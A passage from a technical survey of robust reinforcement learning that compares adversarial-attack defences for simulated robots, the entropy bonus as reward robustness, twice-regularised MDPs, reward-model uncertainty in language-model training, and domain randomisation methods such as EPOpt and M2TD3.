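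For RADIAL, the first term of the bound is the expected loss from worse actions in the states that the agent normally visits. For the walker that never gets up, this term is 19.8R, close to the true gap. The divergence term has a different constant, 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. A fall has an advantage of −198R, so this term comes to about 3,900R, far above the largest possible gap of 200R. In this example, RADIAL's loss is a good estimate of the damage, but the bound only holds with the divergence term, which makes it too loose to be useful.

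The bound for WocaR-RL can't explain why a worst-case critic helps. Its first term, which contains the worst-case advantages, is exactly minus the gap. An appendix to the paper derives a version of the bound by doubling the SA-Reg bound and subtracting the gap from both sides, and the result can never be tighter than the SA-Reg bound. For the fallen walker, it is 2 × 20R − 18R = 22R, compared with 20R for SA-Reg.

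### A weight that changes during training

Trainers normally pick the penalty's weight by trying several values and keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues note that a fixed weight is equivalent to a fixed Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating a constraint. They write the constraint out and let the price change. In the main versions, the agent maximises its ordinary return while the bound on the gap must stay below a fraction η of the current return. After each batch of data, the weight λ becomes

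max(0, λ + step size × (bound − allowed gap))

so it rises while the bound is too high and falls when the policy meets the limit. They call the approach robustness as a constraint, or RaC. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the bounds for SA-Reg and RADIAL. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires instead that the worst-case return never gets worse from one update to the next.

The implementation departs from the theory by estimating the largest reward or advantage from recent data, leaving out terms for the change between successive policies, and rescaling the penalty's gradient to the same size as the return's. The large constants also make the limit hard to meet. With η at 20 per cent and a discount of 0.99, even an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would need D to be at most 0.001. The weight may therefore keep rising until it reaches its cap. Andam and colleagues choose the cap by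 trying values between 0.05 and 1, so to that extent the method replaces one setting to tune with another.

Robustness also depends on the choice of η. On the half-cheetah, tightening this limit from 20 to 10 per cent reduced RaC-Radial's return under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

### Reweighting ordinary runs

The same three researchers published a second method in September 2026, adversarial importance sampling, or Advis. It estimates the worst-case return over many steps without a second critic. Importance sampling uses runs of one policy to estimate the return of another, by giving more weight to runs that the other policy would have been more likely to produce. In Advis the other policy is the agent under attack, with probabilities from RADIAL's pessimistic formula. The weight of a run after t steps is

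product over k ≤ t of π_wc(a_k | s_k) / π_old(a_k | s_k)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. The estimate is the average over runs of the final weight times the return. Training can maximise this estimate, or penalise the squared gap between it and the ordinary return, or penalise the gap only when attacks lower the return. None of the three did best on every task.

The weights vary enormously because they multiply at every step. In the Gaussian example, a good action of 0.2 had a factor of 0.66. Ten such actions in a row give a weight of 0.015, and a hundred give about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A hundred bad ones, at 1.08 each, give a weight of about 3,000. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. Andam and colleagues use several remedies:

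- They increase ε gradually over the first three quarters of training, which keeps the attacked policy close to the normal one while the agent is still fragile.
- They weight each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions can't affect it.
- They divide by the sum of the weights. This adds a small bias but greatly reduces the variance.
- They use short stretches of a run instead of whole episodes, and cap extreme weights.

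Short stretches weaken the method's main advantage over RADIAL, because the estimate doesn't include harm that appears after a stretch ends. The method can optionally carry weights over from one stretch to the next.

Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or at least consistent, which requires π_wc to be a real policy. An attacker has to pick one reading before the agent draws its action, but RADIAL's formula picks the worst reading separately for each possible action, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. In the Gaussian example, if positive actions are good and negative ones bad, the probabilities add up to about 1.014, which inflates the average weight almost fourfold over a hundred steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes much of this error.

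Reweighting also can't supply experience that the agent never had. If none of the recorded runs includes a fall, no choice of weights will show how much a fall would reduce the agent's total reward.

### Testing against 2,328 attackers

Trainers who don't use an adversary in training still need one to test the agent, and the robustness they measure depends on how well they tune that adversary. Both 2026 papers attack each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries, made from 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. The three types of attacker are the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues from 2021, PA-AD, and Robust Sarsa, which learns the value of the agent's actions and picks readings that lead to bad ones.

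The large number matters because good settings for attacking one agent are often poor for another. Andam and colleagues attacked six agents, each trained with a different defence, with 432 versions of PA-AD and found little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent for each agent. A researcher who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses it on the next may therefore find the second agent robust only because the attacker is poorly tuned for it. Averages over attackers can also mislead. In a comparison of five agents, some attackers completely defeated the agent with the best mean and median return.

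The next table gives the return without an attack and under the strongest of the 2,328 attacks. Both papers trained every agent for 2 million steps on networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
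| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL without SA-Reg | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
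| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task. It provided most of WocaR-RL's protection, and the worst-case critic alone gave almost none on the half-cheetah or the walker. Belaire and colleagues had earlier reported a return of 3,895 for WocaR-RL on the walker under PA-AD, but they trained that attacker for only 500 episodes, and the agents may have differed too. ATLA also looks much weaker than in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests. Its return on the half-cheetah under the strongest attack is 343 instead of 2,170, although its undisturbed return is almost the same. Shorter training may explain part of that drop.

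Advis did best among the methods used on their own, which is the comparison its paper makes. Most of the combined and constrained methods beat it on the walker and the half-cheetah, but RaC-Mono did worse than Advis on the walker, as did RaC-Radial on the half-cheetah. On the walker, Advis beat SA-Reg used alone only when results were averaged over roughly the worst 2 per cent of attackers. SA-Reg did better when the average included a larger share of them.

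The differences between the best methods are uncertain, because the standard deviations on the walker are often above 1,000. Andam and colleagues also chose which agent to report for each method using the same full set of attacks as in the final test, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. All the methods are fragile if the errors are larger than expected. When the largest error on the walker doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, Advis's return under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 3,190 to 910, and SA-Reg's fell from 803 to 107.

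SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL trained only slightly faster than ATLA on the half-cheetah. They took 2.19, 2.40 and 2.49 hours respectively, compared with 2.53 for ATLA and 1.18 for ordinary PPO. Convex relaxation took more than a quarter of the time for SA-Reg and RADIAL. ATLA spent twice as long in the simulator, but MuJoCo is so fast that this added only 0.4 hours. The penalties would save much more time with a slow simulator or a real robot. PA-ATLA took 4.57 hours. Advis took 1.67 hours with batches of similar size to the others', and 0.87 with larger batches and more parallel simulators.

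Testing took far more computation than training. Running all 2,328 attackers against one method on one task used about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the constrained-training paper's comparison of eight methods on three tasks used about 33,000 CPU-hours. Random search over up to 56 settings found Robust Sarsa attacks nearly as strong as the strongest from the full grid, but never stronger, so it may be possible to test against that type of attacker with less computation.

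## Uncertain rewards and the entropy bonus

When only the rewards are uncertain, training usually doesn't need an adversary, because the inner minimisation often has a formula that acts as a penalty on the policy. One such penalty is the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its policy's entropy (the randomness of its choices) high. SAC and other standard algorithms already used this bonus before researchers worked out what it protects against.

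### Why rewards are easier than dynamics

For a fixed policy and transition model, let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action a in state s. The return is then

Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

Changing a reward leaves every μ(s, a) unchanged, so the return is linear in the rewards, whereas changing a transition probability alters where the agent goes from then on. Suppose a walker receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each cut of 0.01 in the reward lowers its return by 1, from 100 to 99 and then to 98. A 1 per cent chance of falling at each step lowers the return from 100 to about 50, and a 2 per cent chance lowers it to about 34.

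Linearity keeps the problem manageable even when errors in different states are linked. Suppose the designers have a list of reward functions and don't know which is right. In a tabular problem, an algorithm can search over μ directly, because the rules that tie visits to one state to visits to the next are linear. It looks for the μ whose lowest return across the list is highest. This search is a linear program and doesn't need rectangularity. Kitamura and colleagues proved that with a list of transition models instead, even approximate optimisation can be NP-hard.

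If each reward may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, independently of the others, the worst case subtracts that amount from every reward and leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If a limit instead applies to the combined errors within each state, the worst-case loss depends on the policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that solving this problem is equivalent to solving the ordinary one with a penalty on the policy. When the square root of the summed squared errors is at most α, the penalty is α times the square root of the summed squared action probabilities. With α = 1, the penalty is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action, 0.71 for an even choice between two actions, and 0.5 for an even choice among four.

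### The entropy bonus in one decision

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) explains the value of randomness with rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any player who always makes the same choice. An adversary that sets the rewards can exploit a predictable agent in the same way.

Suppose the agent makes one decision, and the adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it. The adversary's limit is

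log Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε

Raising the reward of one action frees some of the budget for lowering another. Against a policy π, the most harmful choice is Δ(a) = ε + log π(a), so the adversary lowers the rewards of the likeliest actions most. The agent's average loss is then

Σ π(a) · [ε + log π(a)] = ε − H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy. If the agent has two actions and always takes the first, its entropy is zero and it loses ε. The adversary achieves this by making the second action's reward extremely high, which does the agent no good because it never takes that action. If the agent tosses a fair coin, its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and it loses only ε − 0.69.

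The worst-case reward is therefore the ordinary expected reward plus the entropy, minus a constant. Maximising it is the same as training with an entropy bonus, which is called maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) extend the equivalence to longer tasks. Training needs no inner loop, because the bonus already accounts for the adversary's best response.

### What the bonus does not cover

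The protected set has this shape because it makes the formula hold, and it may not match the reward changes the designers worry about. On the hillside, the ledge is worth 7.8 and the detour 6, but the ledge is worth only 3.8 if the penalty for a slip is 300. The table shows the effect of multiplying the entropy by a weight τ.

| Policy | Chance of taking the ledge | Expected reward in the simulator | If a slip costs 300 |
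|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 100% | 7.80 | 3.80 |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 7.54 | 4.11 |
| τ = 5 | 59% | 7.06 | 4.70 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 6.90 | 4.90 |
| Robust choice | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |

No weight on the entropy bonus makes the agent prefer the detour, because the bonus can only push the policy towards randomness and the safe choice here is not random.

The set also depends on how researchers account for the budget. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) points out that plain entropy protects only against increases in reward. With two actions, the worst-case reward equals the MaxEnt objective exactly when ε = 0. At that budget, an adversary that changes both rewards equally must raise them, and the training reward isn't in the set. Eysenbach and Levine state in their theorem that the worst-case reward and the MaxEnt objective are equal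 for some positive ε, but a positive budget lowers the worst-case reward by ε. The best policy is the same either way, since ε is a constant.

Brekelmans and colleagues instead penalise the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. When π₀ is uniform, this leads to the same policy as the entropy bonus, but the constraint becomes

Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

This set contains the training reward, and rewards can now fall as well as rise. The change also resolves a puzzle in Eysenbach and Levine's analysis, where a larger entropy weight seemed to shrink the protected set. The set grows with the weight when measured from a uniform policy.

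The most harmful change subtracts Δ(a) = τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)] from each action's reward. At τ = 1 on the hillside, this lowers the ledge's reward by 0.54 and raises the detour's by 1.26, so both are worth 7.26. Against the best policy, the adversary always makes the actions the policy uses equally good. But the constraint doesn't allow one action's reward to fall while all the others stay the same, whatever the weight τ, so it rules out a slip penalty that is worse than expected.

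In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) trained SAC on altered rewards and tested it on the true ones. On the half-cheetah task, some entropy did better than none, but a large weight on the entropy bonus did worse. Designers therefore still have to tune this weight, much as they would tune the size of an uncertainty set.

The guarantee also applies only to the random policy. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many MaxEnt papers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it, which the guarantee does not cover because it has no entropy.

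### From rewards to dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main result concerns changed dynamics. It applies to a task of T steps with positive rewards, and the proof turns a change in the transition model into a change in the reward:

1. It writes the return under the adversary's model p̃ as an average over runs of the nominal model p, reweighted by the ratio of their probabilities.
2. It takes logarithms and uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Each transition now contributes log p̃ − log p, which acts like a change in reward.
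3. It applies the reward result to the action and the next state together, which produces an entropy bonus for each.

The result is a lower bound on the robust value. To maximise it, the trainer has to replace the reward r with the pessimistic reward

(1/T) · log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state

and then add the usual entropy bonus for actions. The next-state entropy requires a model of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped.

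In a long task, the pessimistic reward is tiny compared with the bonus. Suppose T = 100 and the agent can choose at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 100, with no effect on later states. The pessimistic rewards differ by only log(100)/100 = 0.046. With an entropy weight of 1, the agent takes the better action only about 51 per cent of the time.

The theorem as printed also can't be right. Suppose a task has two actions and a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, and only one state, so its dynamics can't change. A policy that tosses a fair coin has a return of 10, or 16.9 including its entropy, but the theorem gives a lower bound of 10,240. The proof drops the budget ε when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. Subtracting ε inside the exponential repairs the bound without changing which policy maximises it.

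The repaired bound can be very loose. In the same task, the smallest budget that keeps the true dynamics in the set is 6.93. With that budget, the bound is 10 for the fair-coin policy and about 0.01 for a policy that always takes the same action, although both earn exactly 10. The bound is higher for the random policy here even though its randomness makes the agent no safer.

Unlike a KL ball, the uncertainty set can include next states that never occur under the nominal model. But the set depends on the policy, since the constraint averages over the states that the policy visits. An ordinary robust objective fixes the set before comparing policies. Eysenbach and Levine don't know how their set relates to more standard uncertainty sets, and say that MaxEnt training may not be robust to the standard ones.

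### Tests against trained adversaries

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt training with the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, which train an adversary. They changed the mass of three simulated robots and averaged 30 episodes for each of five training runs. With a large entropy weight, MaxEnt training was competitive with both methods and sometimes better. With a small weight, it was less robust.

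The older methods used an older learning algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also gave them larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. None of these changes helped much overall, though larger networks made one of the adversarial methods the best on heavy hoppers.

Other tests suggest why the bonus helps. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, the ordinary policy learned one route and the MaxEnt policy learned many. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, but some of the MaxEnt policy's routes still worked. When they moved the puck after 20 steps, only the policy with the largest entropy weight could handle large shifts.

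In a task where the robot inserts a peg into a hole, a search algorithm looked for the most harmful hole position. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the MaxEnt policy still succeeded, and neither succeeded at larger distances.

Training a policy with an entropy bonus differs from adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task, the added noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into penalised areas. The MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

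These tests appear to use each task's ordinary reward instead of the pessimistic one, so they support MaxEnt training as engineers normally use it but provide little evidence about the theorem. A further test on reward robustness is close to circular, because it scores policies by r − log π, and the average of that score is the MaxEnt objective, up to the entropy weight.

### Twice-regularised decision processes

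Derman and colleagues get an exact result for changed dynamics by choosing a more convenient set. They let the transition probabilities in each state depart from the nominal ones by at most a radius β, measured by the same norm as the reward errors. The worst case then subtracts

(α + γβ · ‖V‖) · ‖π_s‖

from the ordinary update, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values over all states and ‖π_s‖ is the length of the list of action probabilities. The penalty depends on both the policy and the values, so they call these problems twice regularised.

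The set is larger than it should be, because it includes "models" whose probabilities don't add up to 1. With next states worth 10, 6 and 0 and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives 6.23, while the correct worst case for an L2 ball is 6.69. If every value were 100 higher, the penalty would grow from 1.17 to 18.3, even though the differences between the values would be the same.

The convergence proof again limits the radius β, which for this norm must be below (1 − γ)/γ divided by the square root of the number of states. At a discount of 0.99, that is about 0.002 with 25 states and 0.0001 with 10,000. To show that the resulting policy is optimal, the proof uses a further condition. It involves a minimum that Derman and colleagues find hard to interpret, but which equals the smallest transition probability from the state. If an action can't reach some state in one step, as in almost any grid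 world, the condition allows only a radius of zero.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much computing time the penalty saves. In a maze with 25 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a general-purpose solver for the inner minimisation. The comparison with the solver overstates the penalty's advantage, since faster robust methods already existed for several norms.

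They also added the penalty to a deep Q-network, which learns action values with a neural network. A network has no table from which to compute ‖V‖, so they estimated it from batches of stored experience and smoothed the estimate over time. Each learning step took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary network, 0.83 with the penalty and 7.7 with the solver. They tested the agents on three small control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and driving a car up a hill), with five training runs each. The penalised agents were about as robust as those trained with the solver, and both usually beat ordinary training when the physics changed, although the three methods did not differ when the pole's mass changed.

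It is unclear why the penalty helped. The deep version uses an (s, a)-rectangular set with the same radius everywhere, so it subtracts the same amount from every target. Like Zhou and colleagues' weight penalty, this can change which action is best only if episodes can end. Episodes do end in these tasks, but the agent is rewarded simply for balancing longer or finishing sooner, so a small constant penalty doesn't change the best policy. The gains may therefore come from the penalty's effect on network training. For the penalty to change the best policy, the radius has to vary, for example with a larger radius where data are scarce, or the set has to be s-rectangular, so that the penalty favours random policies.

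### A formula for the worst model

The penalty gives the worst-case value, but an exact policy gradient also needs to know how often the agent would visit each state under the worst model. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive that model for norm balls whose probabilities do add up to 1. In the (s, a)-rectangular case it is

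worst P(s′ | s, a) = nominal P(s′ | s, a) − β(s, a) · u(s′)

where u(s′) is positive for states with high values and negative for states with low ones. For an L2 ball, u is each value's distance from the average, divided by the overall spread. With states worth 10, 6 and 0, u is about 0.66, 0.09 and −0.75. A radius of 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17, which gives the 6.69 above.

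The same list u applies to every state and action, and only its size β varies, so the worst model is a rank-one change to the nominal one. A standard formula converts the visiting frequencies under the nominal model into those under the worst model, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the worst model from scratch.

On randomly generated problems, computing this gradient took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as an ordinary policy gradient for the L1 norm. With 500 states and 50 actions, a method based on linear programming took 925 times as long for (s, a)-rectangular sets and 5,343 times as long for s-rectangular ones. Norms without a simple formula need an extra search, and with it the new method took up to 4.9 times as long as the ordinary gradient. These experiments measured only time, not how robust the resulting policies were. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision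 Processes* (2025) uses the same rank-one structure to improve policies for non-rectangular sets.

Both formulas are hard to use with deep networks because, like the earlier norm-ball formulas, they need a quantity computed over all states. The correction to the visiting frequencies is even harder to estimate. It amounts to starting the agent from each state in proportion to u, but some of these proportions are negative, so a simulator can't sample from them directly. Kumar and colleagues say it is unclear how to get an unbiased estimate from samples, and they leave deep networks to future work. Their proofs also rely on properties of norms, and they don't know whether the method extends to sets such as KL balls.

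### Language models and learned rewards

Language models are a natural example of reward uncertainty. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score may be wrong, but the dynamics are certain if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, because adding a word to a text has a perfectly predictable result.

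Developers usually subtract a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the language model as it was before this training. Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as an application of their analysis, and their formula applies directly with the starting model as π₀. The worst-case reward lowers an answer's score by τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)], so the assumed error in the reward model is largest for the answers whose probability has risen most in training. If an answer's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 and τ is 0.1, its score falls by 0.62.

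This reading also shows that the penalty guards better against rare answers that the reward model overrates than against common faults that it overrates. The set lets the score of a group of answers fall by at most τ log(1/q), where q is the group's total probability under the starting model. Suppose half of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model overrates flattery by 1 point. With τ at 0.1, the set allows for an error of at most 0.07 in the scores of those answers. For an answer that the starting model would give one time in a million, it allows for an error of up to 1.38.

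A trainer can also fit several reward models and optimise against the worst of them. The simplest way gives each answer its lowest score from any model. This needs no inner loop beyond comparing a few numbers, but the worst model can differ from answer to answer, much as the worst case can differ from state to state in a rectangular set. Suppose one model scores three answers 10, 0 and 3, and another scores them 0, 10 and 3. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 3, so the policy always gives the third answer and scores 3. Choosing the first two with equal probability would average 5 under either model.

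Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tested this shortcut on ten simpler problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. Using the lowest reward for each action achieved 56 per cent of the best possible worst-case reward, slightly less than the 60 per cent achieved by choosing at random. Alternating between finding a suitable single reward function and computing the MaxEnt policy for it achieved 91 per cent.

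When training a language model, the trainer could give each reward model a weight and raise the weights of those under which the current policy has the lowest average score. This adds one small update per round and doesn't require a second language model as the adversary. The protection still depends on which reward models are included, because those trained on the same comparisons may all overrate the same answers, and then none of them represents the true reward.

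**Rewards correlated with a proxy.** A broader set contains every reward whose correlation with the learned score, the proxy, is at least ρ on the starting model's answers. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those answers, and the policy's average proxy score m is not negative, the worst-case true reward is

ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over answers sampled from the starting model. The formula follows from splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls the uncorrelated part and lowers it for answers whose probability the policy has raised by more than the proxy score accounts for.

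Suppose ρ is 0.8, the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the policy keeps only the starting model's highest-scoring answers:

| Share of answers kept | Average proxy score | Worst-case true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −3.62 |

Keeping the top tenth can thus leave the true reward slightly below the starting model's, even with a correlation of 0.8. If the policy instead raised each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy score, the second term would be zero and the worst case would be ρm.

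This max-min problem doesn't need an inner loop either, but χ² is hard to estimate for long answers. If training makes each of 100 words 10 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes almost 14,000 times as likely, and χ² averages the squares of such ratios. A few samples can then dominate the estimate, as with the run weights in Advis. The KL penalty is much easier to estimate from samples because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is only about 9.5 for the same answer. However, it corresponds to a different set of possible rewards.

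## Randomised training and what comparative tests show

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings at random during training instead of searching for the worst case. It optimises average return rather than the robust value, but in comparative tests it often does better than methods that train an adversary.

### One network and random physics

Before each episode, the trainer draws the simulator's physical parameters at random from chosen ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside pushes among the usual choices. The agent acts for one episode with these values, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC updates the agent's policy from the result.

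The method scales because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one episode with one random draw gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. In the same way, one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the average in the Bellman equation. A minimum can't be estimated this way, because we can't tell from an episode with a friction of 0.4 whether 0.3 would have been worse. Randomised training needs only one policy and an ordinary loss, with no inner loop.

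Randomised training also suits simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once, because each copy can have its own parameters. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with ordinary PPO and randomised PPO for 1,500 rounds each. In every round, 4,096 copies took 24 steps each, which makes about 147 million steps per method. ATLA, which trains the agent and an adversary in turn, completed only 750 rounds in the same number of steps.

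On the hillside, an agent trained with slip probabilities between 0 and 0.05 takes the ledge, and so gives up 1.5 per crossing in the worst case. The detour would have been better in 27 per cent of its training episodes, but the ledge's total advantage in the other episodes is larger. More training won't change the agent's choice, because the ledge is the best policy on average.

### Choosing the range

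Designers can make a randomised agent more cautious by widening the range of slip probabilities used in training. If they draw the probability from 0 to 0.08, the ledge is worth only 5.6 on average and the agent takes the detour. It also takes the detour when the true probability is 0.02, and so earns 1.8 less per crossing on average than it would on the ledge. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes randomised policies as often inefficient or conservative.

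Wide ranges can also make a task needlessly hard to learn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that they can reduce precision in fast, accurate movements and produce implausible combinations of parameters from which the agent learns the wrong habits. It recommends measuring the real robot first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

Even a randomisation range that contains the test conditions may not help. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares training without randomisation to training with four ranges of increasing width. The narrowest range often improved results near the nominal settings, and wider ones could undo part of that gain. When the physics shifted further, the two widest ranges overlapped with the test conditions but didn't consistently beat the narrower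 ones. On one task, finger-spin, the narrowest range did well even though the test conditions lay outside it.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a trade-off between adversarial training and randomisation. An adversary can learn faster than the agent and destabilise training. Randomisation needs no adversary, but it depends on ranges that designers still have to tune. It is also not always the better option, since EWoK outperformed it on cart-pole while training only in the nominal environment.

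### Training on the worst fraction

A trainer can also aim between the average and the worst case by maximising the average return over the worst fraction of environments. This objective is plain domain randomisation when the fraction is 100 per cent, and it approaches the robust objective as the fraction nears zero. On the hillside, the worst tenth of the range runs from 0.045 to 0.05. The ledge is worth about 4.8 there, so the agent takes the detour, as it would for any fraction below about 55 per cent.

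Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this aim into an algorithm. With the fraction at 10 per cent, each round goes like this:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters and run the policy once with each.
2. Rank the runs by return and keep the worst 24.
3. Make an ordinary policy-gradient update from those 24 runs.

Ranking the runs replaces the adversary, but it requires simulating 216 runs that aren't used in the update. Using only a small fraction of the runs from the start made learning unstable, probably because an agent that learns only from its worst runs has trouble discovering good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used every run for the first 100 rounds and the worst tenth for the next 100.

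Their stated objective ranks environments, but the algorithm ranks single runs, which also depend on luck. If the designers knew that the slip probability was exactly 0.02, the worst tenth of runs along the ledge would still contain all the slips and average −12, so the agent would take the detour even though nothing about the model was uncertain. The difference matters less in MuJoCo, where the physics is deterministic and the only sources of luck are the starting position and the policy's randomness.

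Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested each policy on a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All sampled runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

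Randomisation alone produced most of the improvement in average return. Training on the worst tenth then lowered the average by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rose much less, so the policy still failed on some combinations of parameters, and halving the fraction again barely helped with those.

In another test, the torso mass stayed fixed in training while the other three parameters varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as well as when the mass had also varied in training.

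Rajeswaran and colleagues can also correct a badly chosen range by updating the distribution of parameters after each run in the target environment. When the target hopper's mass and friction were far from the initial guess, 11 runs were enough to learn a good policy. They estimate that learning from scratch in the target environment would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

### Learning the worst physical parameters

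If the uncertainty is limited to a few physical parameters, an algorithm can search for their worst values directly. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method...* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) does this with M2TD3, which extends TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Its critic takes the physical parameters ω as an extra input, so Q(s, a, ω) estimates the return of action a in state s for a robot with those parameters.

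1. The trainer sets ω in the simulator for one episode, and the algorithm stores every step together with ω.
2. The critic learns from a batch of stored steps.
3. The algorithm keeps several guesses at the worst ω, five in the standard version. For each guess, it averages the critic's estimates over a batch of states, and it selects the guess with the lowest average.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise that average and the selected guess to lower it.

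Early episodes use values of ω from the whole range, and later ones use values near the current guesses, where the critic has to be most accurate. If a guess gets too close to another or is rarely the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random one. Using several guesses reduces the risk that the search gets stuck in a local minimum. On a pole-balancing task, the worst-case return was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

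The adversary is a short list of numbers instead of a network. Because ω stays fixed for a whole episode, the method also avoids the pessimism of rectangular sets, which allow a floor to be slippery in one aisle and not in the next. Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with M3DDPG, whose adversary can pick a new ω at every step, and found M3DDPG too cautious. It had lower returns on most tasks even when both methods used the same base algorithm.

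Domain randomisation, EPOpt and M2TD3 all require a simulator with adjustable parameters and a range for each. M2TD3 also feeds the parameter values to its critic, while the other two only sample them. After training, none of the three policies needs the parameter values as input. Methods such as double sampling and EWoK use only the nominal simulator, so they suit cases where nobody can list what might be wrong with the simulator.

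### Average and worst case on the same parameters

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with randomised TD3 on 19 simulated tasks, each with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained ten policies with each method on each task, then tested each policy on every combination of ten values per parameter, up to 1,000 in total. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Uncertain parameters | Worst case: M2TD3 / randomised | Average: M2TD3 / randomised |
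|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 4,130 / 1,640 | 5,440 / 6,320 |
| Half-cheetah | 3 | 930 / 1,090 | 3,790 / 5,540 |
| Hopper | 3 | 284 / 210 | 850 / 1,500 |
| Pole balancing | 1 | 822 / 318 | 966 / 932 |
| Walker | 3 | 1,940 / 1,320 | 4,270 / 4,480 |
| "Small" half-cheetah | 1 | 5,270 / 6,760 | 6,000 / 8,110 |

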